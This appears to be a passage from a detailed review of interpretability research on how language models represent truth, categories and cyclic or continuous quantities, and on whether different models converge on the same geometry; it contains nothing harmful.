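This difference in length does not yet give a direction that separates true pairs from false ones. The false pairs France-Rome and Italy-Paris swap the capitals of the true pairs France-Paris and Italy-Rome. The four leftover terms of one false pair are exactly the negatives of the other's, so the two false activations have the same sum as the two true ones. A linear probe therefore cannot score both true pairs above both false pairs.

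Normalisation solves the problem. The activation at the attribute is half of the sum above plus the token's own vector and a vector for its position, each of length 1. Its squared length is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length changes the position coordinate from 1 to 1/√2 = 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones, so a cut-off between these values now separates them.

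The same step changes the next prediction. After "France, Paris, Japan", only "Tokyo" has a raised score. After "France, Rome, Japan", "Paris" ties with "Tokyo" because out_Paris was not cancelled. The longer activation also shrinks both scores, so the model is less confident.

### Memorising facts, then separating true from false

When Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the embeddings and the attention, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even in false examples, but a linear probe could not yet separate true examples from false ones. The probe abruptly began to succeed after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident on false examples.

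The order makes sense, because the model has nothing to compare "Rome" with until it has learned that France goes with Paris. The second phase appeared later when false examples were rarer. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not when there were no false examples.

In the simplest version of the model, however, the separation appeared even when all training examples were true, so correlated falsehoods are not strictly necessary for it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that trainable attention explains the difference, because it lets a model trained only on true examples learn to ignore the first pair.

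The same two phases appeared in transformers with two to nine layers trained on English sentences about topics such as where people work. These sentences came in pairs that were either both true or both false, so the experiment shows what happens if the hypothesis holds but doesn't test whether ordinary text fits it. Each model also learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment cannot explain why a probe trained on number comparisons works on Spanish translations, or why other probes fail to transfer.

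### Checks on pretrained models

In LLaMA3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the average true and false activations in layer 11 tended to raise the probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis. But models continue many kinds of patterns in their prompts, including runs of wrong answers, so we cannot tell from the drop what in the training text caused it. The steering experiment also had no comparison with random directions.

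The most direct check tracks Pythia-6.9B through training. The researchers gave the model statements preceded by true or false context and trained a probe to classify that context as true or false. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was after false context, measured by the entropy of its prediction.

| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of the probe | Extra entropy after false context |
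|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases here, but the lag is small. By step 10,000, memorisation had reached 63% of its final level and the probe about half of its final advantage over chance. Continued training on new facts might blur the phases in this way. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model's specific mechanism therefore has no support in a large model so far, and they present it as one possible route among others.

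Larger training runs look even less orderly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested checkpoints of the OLMo3 models on popular misconceptions and on claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The labelled examples in the prompts were all obvious truths and falsehoods. During training, the models repeatedly switched between judging whether claims were true and judging whether they sounded true, even after trillions of tokens. The paper measured the models' answers, not their activations, so a truth direction could persist through these switches while the models' reliance on it varies.

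### Matching, majority and truth

The toy model separates statements whose attribute matches the subject from those whose attribute does not. In affirmative statements, a match is the same as truth. The p used earlier for negation is always +1 in these statements, so the general truth direction G and the polarity-sensitive direction P cannot be distinguished, and the toy model could equally explain P. To produce G, a model would also have to reverse the result of the comparison after "not", and the theory does not include that step.

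In the toy model, "true" only means "the attribute that usually follows this subject". The false attributes are random, so no single false attribute follows a subject as often as the true one. Falsehoods in real text are often systematic, as when many texts repeat the same misconception.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%, with the other 50% spread across all the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, and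 smaller models also showed no preference for the truth. Consistency doesn't fully explain the difference, since the correct solution still received 56% under another false rule.

Krestnikov did not look at activations, but the result points to a weakness in the toy model. Suppose its false examples followed a fixed rule, such as pairing each country with its neighbour's capital. Knowing which rule applies would then help prediction even more than before, so training would favour representing it. The resulting direction would separate two sources of text, but at ρ = 0.5 the statistics would not indicate which source was true.

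### From origin to use

The two theories explain structures that arise at different points in a model's computation. The hierarchy is already present in fixed word vectors and requires only counts of word pairs. The truth signal appears only after the model has compared a subject with an attribute, and in Ravfogel and colleagues' account it develops because it improves predictions. These differences do not establish whether the model uses either structure.

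Co-occurrence weakens one argument that language models use these structures. Park and colleagues derived right angles from what a category vector should be able to do. If word2vec, which does not generate sentences, has the same right angles, finding them in Gemma is no evidence that Gemma needs such a vector. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

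But a structure that comes from co-occurrence can still affect a model's output. In the last layer it does so automatically, because the unembedding vectors determine the scores. If "bird" and "fish" have similar vectors, an activation that raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. In earlier layers, training can adapt later blocks to use whatever the earlier ones make available. Sakata and colleagues' steering experiments, which changed a model's answers about parent categories, are evidence that later blocks do use the structure for some categories. The result of such an experiment does not depend on how the structure first arose.

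A structure that arises because it improves predictions can include directions the model doesn't use. In the toy model, for example, the position coordinate separates true from false, but the output layer does not use it, so changing it after normalisation would not change any prediction. The model becomes less confident because normalisation also shrinks the attribute scores, and the probe detects a side effect of that same step.

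The evidence that larger models use their truth directions comes from steering. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, steering along truth vectors switched a model's true-or-false answer in almost all cases, with Qwen as the main exception. The effect depends on the task, since Ying and colleagues found that steering along their general truth direction slightly lowered the probability of correct answers.

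The shape of a structure does not necessarily show how a model uses it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converting 14 into February. Because months form a circle, a model could instead rotate halfway round. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14 or, oddly, 114.

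The circle of months was present at the word "August", but at the end of the question, where the model computes the answer, it appeared only in layers 22 to 25. The addition happened earlier, in layer 18, and relied on different circles, which represent numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other divisors. Steering along these circles changed the answers, but only when the steering was strong. A probe can find both kinds of circle, so it took the interventions to show which kind the addition depends on. The model may still use the circle of months for something else, such as turning the sum back into a month.

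No comparable experiment exists for the split between plants and animals. One could train small models on text with invented words, where the words' co-occurrence patterns follow one category tree and explicit sentences such as "a dax is a kind of wug" follow another. The co-occurrence theory predicts that the vectors will mostly follow the first tree. If the models' answers about categories followed the second tree, and steering along the first tree's splits didn't change those answers, then the geometry would reflect patterns in the text but the models would not use it to classify things.

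## Do the findings add up to one geometry of concepts?

Researchers often write about "the geometry of concepts" as if there were only one. The phrase can stand for at least four different claims:

1. **Common format:** every concept is a direction or a vector.
2. **Common measure:** a single inner product turns relations of meaning into angles.
3. **Common system:** categories, hierarchies and truth are parts of one structure.
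4. **Common across models:** different models arrive at the same arrangement.

The claims need separate tests because one can be true without the others. For example, two models could both store every concept as a direction but arrange those directions in unrelated ways.

### Days on a circle

Days of the week are the best-known exception to the first claim. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features by the similarity of their directions and looked for groups that need more than one dimension. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle.

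Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude don't form an irreducible feature, because knowing a place's latitude tells us little about its longitude. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. Few other groups were easy to interpret, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

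A linear probe can still pick out any single day on the circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are evenly spaced, the projections onto Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A probe with a cut-off of 0.8 therefore picks out only Monday. But no single direction preserves the cyclic order, in which Sunday is next to Monday. Monday's direction in this plane is also not a category vector by Park and colleagues' definition, because adding it raises the odds of "Tuesday" relative to "Thursday".

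Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a representation is linear if features combine by adding their vectors and a feature grows more intense as its vector grows longer. Neither condition requires a feature to have only one dimension, so a circular feature can meet both.

Olah also suggests testing whether a circle is one continuous feature or a set of separate ones by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that it does, because "very late on Monday" moved the activation in Mistral 7B towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

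They then steered the activation halfway towards the next day and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same length from early to late, along a direction outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the time of day mostly outside the circle.

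The space between the days also appears to be mostly empty. When a prompt left the day uncertain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves"), activations moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. At an even split between two days, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre. This fits Olah's second condition, in that a less certain Monday corresponds to a shorter Monday vector. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. They note that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

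### Counting characters on a curve

The number of characters in a line of text is closer to a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in text with a fixed line width. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, there is room for a space and the word "tin", which bring the total to 46. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so that word has to go on the next line.

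The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Yet a linear probe after the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can be accurate even when the path is curved, just as a climber's height on a spiral staircase predicts how far they have walked.

Because the counts lie along a curve, a linear score can detect a particular range of them. It can be highest in the middle of the curve and lower on both sides. Along a straight line, a linear score only rises or only falls, so a cut-off can separate high counts from low ones but cannot pick out the middle. Gurnee and colleagues found ten sparse features that divide the curve into ranges, including one that fires at counts of about 35 to 55.

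Replacing only the part of the activation in these six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. The final decision is linear again. The model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

The exact shape of the curve may matter less to the model's performance than its neatness suggests. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a helix fitted a model's activations fairly well for counts of 20 to 150 (R² of 0.69), but poorly when the range extended to 300 (0.18). Training the model to follow an ideal helix raised the R² for the smaller range to 0.93, and line breaks were off by 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the task raised that R² only to 0.73, but reduced the error to 4.6 characters.

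These cases refute the claim that every concept is a single direction, but not the weaker claim that concepts occupy subspaces of a few dimensions and combine by addition. Both claims are called linear representation, and the speaker in the recorded talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* counts at least three distinct things that researchers have studied under that name.

### Cosines that measure different things

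The second claim requires one way of measuring angles that works for all concepts. The studies of category vectors and of truth probes both replace the ordinary cosine, but with different measures.

| | Category vectors (Park and colleagues) | Truth probes (Ying and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors compared | Estimated from unembedding vectors | Weights of trained probes |
| Layer | Last | Middle |
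| Weighting matrix | Inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors | Covariance of the activations for a set of test statements |
| Meaning of a zero | In theory, changing one concept leaves the other alone | The two probes' scores are uncorrelated on those statements |

The choice of matrix can change the sign of a cosine. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the unembedding vectors have variances of 4 and 1 along the two coordinates, the first measure weights the coordinates by the inverse variances, 1/4 and 1, and gives a cosine of (0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 1) = −0.6. If the activations have variances of 9 and 1, the second measure weights the coordinates by those variances and gives (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

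Neither number is wrong, and neither changes if we rescale the model's coordinates consistently, but they measure different things. They would agree for every pair of vectors only if the covariance of the activations were proportional to the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, and neither theory requires that. So a cosine of 0.1 between two category vectors can't be compared directly with a cosine of 0.1 between two truth probes.

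The truth measure even uses a different inner product for each set of test statements, because each set has its own covariance matrix. If the activations for another set had variances of 1 and 9, the same two probes would have a cosine of −0.8.

The ordinary cosine may be good enough. The best evidence comes from *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), which compared the middle layers of models with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. For each scale, Kozlowski and Boutyline built an axis from the average difference between ten pairs of opposites.

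In two Llama models, words' positions on each axis correlated with their human ratings on the matching scale, at values from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. The cosines between the axes closely followed the correlations between the scales in the survey. For example, if people tended to rate beautiful things as soft, the axes for beauty and softness pointed in similar directions.

When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word along one axis, the model's judgements of that word on other scales also shifted, roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the axes. These shifts were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

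The baseline for the axes as a group is weaker. Three directions accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with 9.4% if the axes were perpendicular. Axes built from random pairs of words would be a fairer baseline, and they would probably also exceed 9.4%, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

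The results also conflict with the reasoning behind the causal inner product, which puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Softness and beauty can, since something can be soft and ugly or hard and beautiful. Kozlowski and Boutyline treat the angle between such axes as information about how the concepts are associated, whereas Park and colleagues would choose coordinates that make the axes perpendicular, which removes the association. No single inner product can both preserve and remove these associations.

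### Could truth have parents and children?

The third claim would put truth in the same structure as categories. The theory of category vectors can't do this, because truth has no fixed set of tokens. Using the tokens "true" and "false" doesn't help. Their unembedding vectors give a direction for which of those two words comes next, and the correct next word depends on the question. The survey above had a scale from true to untrue, but it measured people's associations with single words such as "army", which are neither true nor false.

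A child category's vector is the parent's vector plus a step, and the truth direction for one subject might likewise be a general truth direction plus a part specific to that subject. This is only an analogy, because a category vector represents membership in a set of words, while a truth direction represents the contrast between two sets of statements. Ying and colleagues' model also has subspaces shared by overlapping groups of domains, and these groups need not form a tree.

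To test the analogy, let δ_k be the average activation of true statements in each domain k minus that of false ones, measured in one layer with one inner product chosen in advance. The average of δ over m other domains gives an estimate, ĝ, of the parent. We can then check whether the step δ_k − ĝ is at a right angle to ĝ.

As with categories, interpreting the result requires the right baseline. Suppose each δ_k is g + d_k, where the shared part g and all the specific parts d_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The expected cosine is then −1/(m + 1). Without the shared part, it is −1/√(m + 1).

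| Domains used for the parent | With a shared part | Without a shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| 24 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

With only four domains, the analogy would thus predict a cosine of −0.20, but with 24, the same value would be evidence against the analogy. The parent also has to exclude domain k, because the steps from an average to its own members cancel out, as they did for categories.

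A cosine near the first column would show that the truth directions share a component, but not that they form a hierarchy. Testing for a hierarchy would take at least two levels, such as facts divided into biology and geography, and fiction divided into novels and films. If there is a hierarchy, the truth directions for biology and geography should be more similar to each other than to the direction for novels, and the steps between levels should be perpendicular. As a control, the same analysis should find no hierarchy in groups that cut across subjects, such as statements with the same sentence template. Running the test on ordinary categories in the same layer would also measure truth and categories on the same scale, which has not been done in the work compared here.

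Even a positive result might show only that the two structures have the same form, because language models also use that form for things unrelated to categories or truth. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear" and measured how the activation changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The average change is a vector that points from the first fact to the second, whoever the facts are about. With new names, its cosine with the measured change was about 0.9 in all three main models.

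Zhou then added such vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen answered with the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%, while random directions of the same length almost never worked. These directions add up, span few dimensions and affect the output, as one would hope of any concept's direction, but they encode the order in which facts appear. Sharing these properties with category vectors therefore doesn't make them part of a system of meanings, and it wouldn't show that truth directions are part of one either.

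### Do different models agree?

The fourth claim is best known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they all model the same reality.

Most of the debate concerns two measures of similarity between a vision model's activations for images and a language model's activations for their captions. Nearest-neighbour overlap counts how many of the k items closest to a given item are the same in both models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tabulates the dot products between all pairs of items in each model and measures how well the two tables match. CKA is 1 for a perfect match, and rotating either model's activations doesn't change it.

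Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more similar by chance. CKA between unrelated activations rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the matching of images and captions, repeated the whole analysis, and rescaled the scores to set the level that chance can reach to zero.

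They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

Two later papers dispute parts of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. Agreement on the links also rose with capability, which suggests convergence beyond small neighbourhoods. The trend flattened when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

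But a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the tree links that models share, so the tree measure mostly captures the same information as neighbour overlap. They also found that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. For one family of language models, this correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, while comparisons at fixed layers kept their sign. Shi and colleagues therefore regard convergence on overall geometry as an open question.

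The distinction matters for categories and truth because right angles depend on distances. Every item can have the same nearest neighbours in two models even if every angle differs. Shared nearest neighbours, the best-supported form of convergence, are therefore no evidence that hierarchical orthogonality, or any other claim about angles, holds across models.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared language models of different sizes within the same family. They took the same 20,000 tokens in each model and computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors. These cosines correlated strongly across sizes in the GPT-2 family. In Llama 3, the correlation was strong for the unembedding vectors but not for the input vectors of the larger models, which learn the two sets separately. The correlation was weak across the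 Gemma 2 models. Models in a family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, so some agreement is unsurprising.

Lee and colleagues used this similarity to transfer steering vectors for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy between models. They did so with a linear map fitted from the unembedding vectors of one model to those of another. Vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters usually steered the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. A fitted map can stretch and skew the space, so its success shows that directions in the two models correspond, but it doesn't show that the angles between those directions are the same.

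Hu, Niu and Varma studied a wider variety of models, 23 from six families. They placed about 300 words in the same prompts and compared the models' activations at the same relative depth. CKA, corrected for small samples, was above 0.7 for most pairs of models. Agreement fell when they shuffled the words among the prompts or replaced one of the models with word2vec. The models therefore share something about how context affects a word, beyond simple co-occurrence. However, three of the Mistral models are compressed versions of a larger one, so the models are not all independent.

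Two models can also differ a lot and still have a CKA of 0.7. Suppose they share one coordinate with a variance of 10, and each has 40 other coordinates, each with a variance of 1, that are unrelated to the other model's. Because CKA squares the variances, it comes to 10²/(10² + 40) = 0.71, although the models share only a fifth of their variance. Agreement on a few broad distinctions, such as abstract versus concrete, could therefore produce a high score without any agreement on birds and mammals.

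Kozlowski and Boutyline obtained similar results with Qwen and Llama models, but they compared each model with people, not with the other models. If two models each have a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.28.

### The case for one geometry and the case against

People who think concepts share one geometry can accept that some form circles and others form curves or trees. In their view, the shape of a representation reflects the relations between the things it represents, so months form a circle because the year repeats, and counts form a curve because each number has neighbours. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) makes the most ambitious version of this argument. In its experiments, the distance between two points on a curve of activations matched the distance between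 the output probabilities they lead to. The paper concludes that the results fit the hypothesis that "conceptual structure constrains the geometry of both representation and behavior".

Kozlowski and Boutyline add that a model would benefit from giving related concepts similar directions, because whatever it learns about one would carry over to the others. Hu and colleagues extend the idea to context. They predicted how a word's activation would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, giving the most weight to words that move similarly to it in a second model. This fits with the common statistical origin of some of these structures, since models trained on similar text would learn similar relations.

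This is a good case for the view that geometry reflects relations between words. It doesn't require a universal inner product or right angles, and it doesn't specify a shape for truth. The evidence comes almost entirely from words, numbers, dates and captioned images. None of these cross-model comparisons tests whether two models separate true from false statements in the same way.

Some people doubt that the shapes explain how a model works. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* assumes that "things are nonlinear unless proven otherwise", and argues that expecting everything nonlinear to be unimportant is wishful because we use neural networks to learn functions we couldn't have designed. The methods may hide this problem, since a linear probe can find only what is linearly readable.

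The experiments on cyclic concepts give this view some support. Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" by replacing the day's position on the circle. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does such sums with ordinary base-10 addition. The findings are compatible if later layers get the day from the circle and do the sum in another way. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly.

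Gupta and colleagues' results also weaken the link between activations and behaviour. When they steered around the circle of days near the output, the predictions changed smoothly, as in the *Manifold Steering* experiments. When they steered in the second layer, the output barely changed near each day and then changed abruptly on the way to the next. A smooth change from steering near the output is less informative, because few layers remain to alter the signal before it becomes a prediction.

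Character counting is the hardest case for sceptics because the computation uses the shape of the curves themselves. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a fixed offset, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near.
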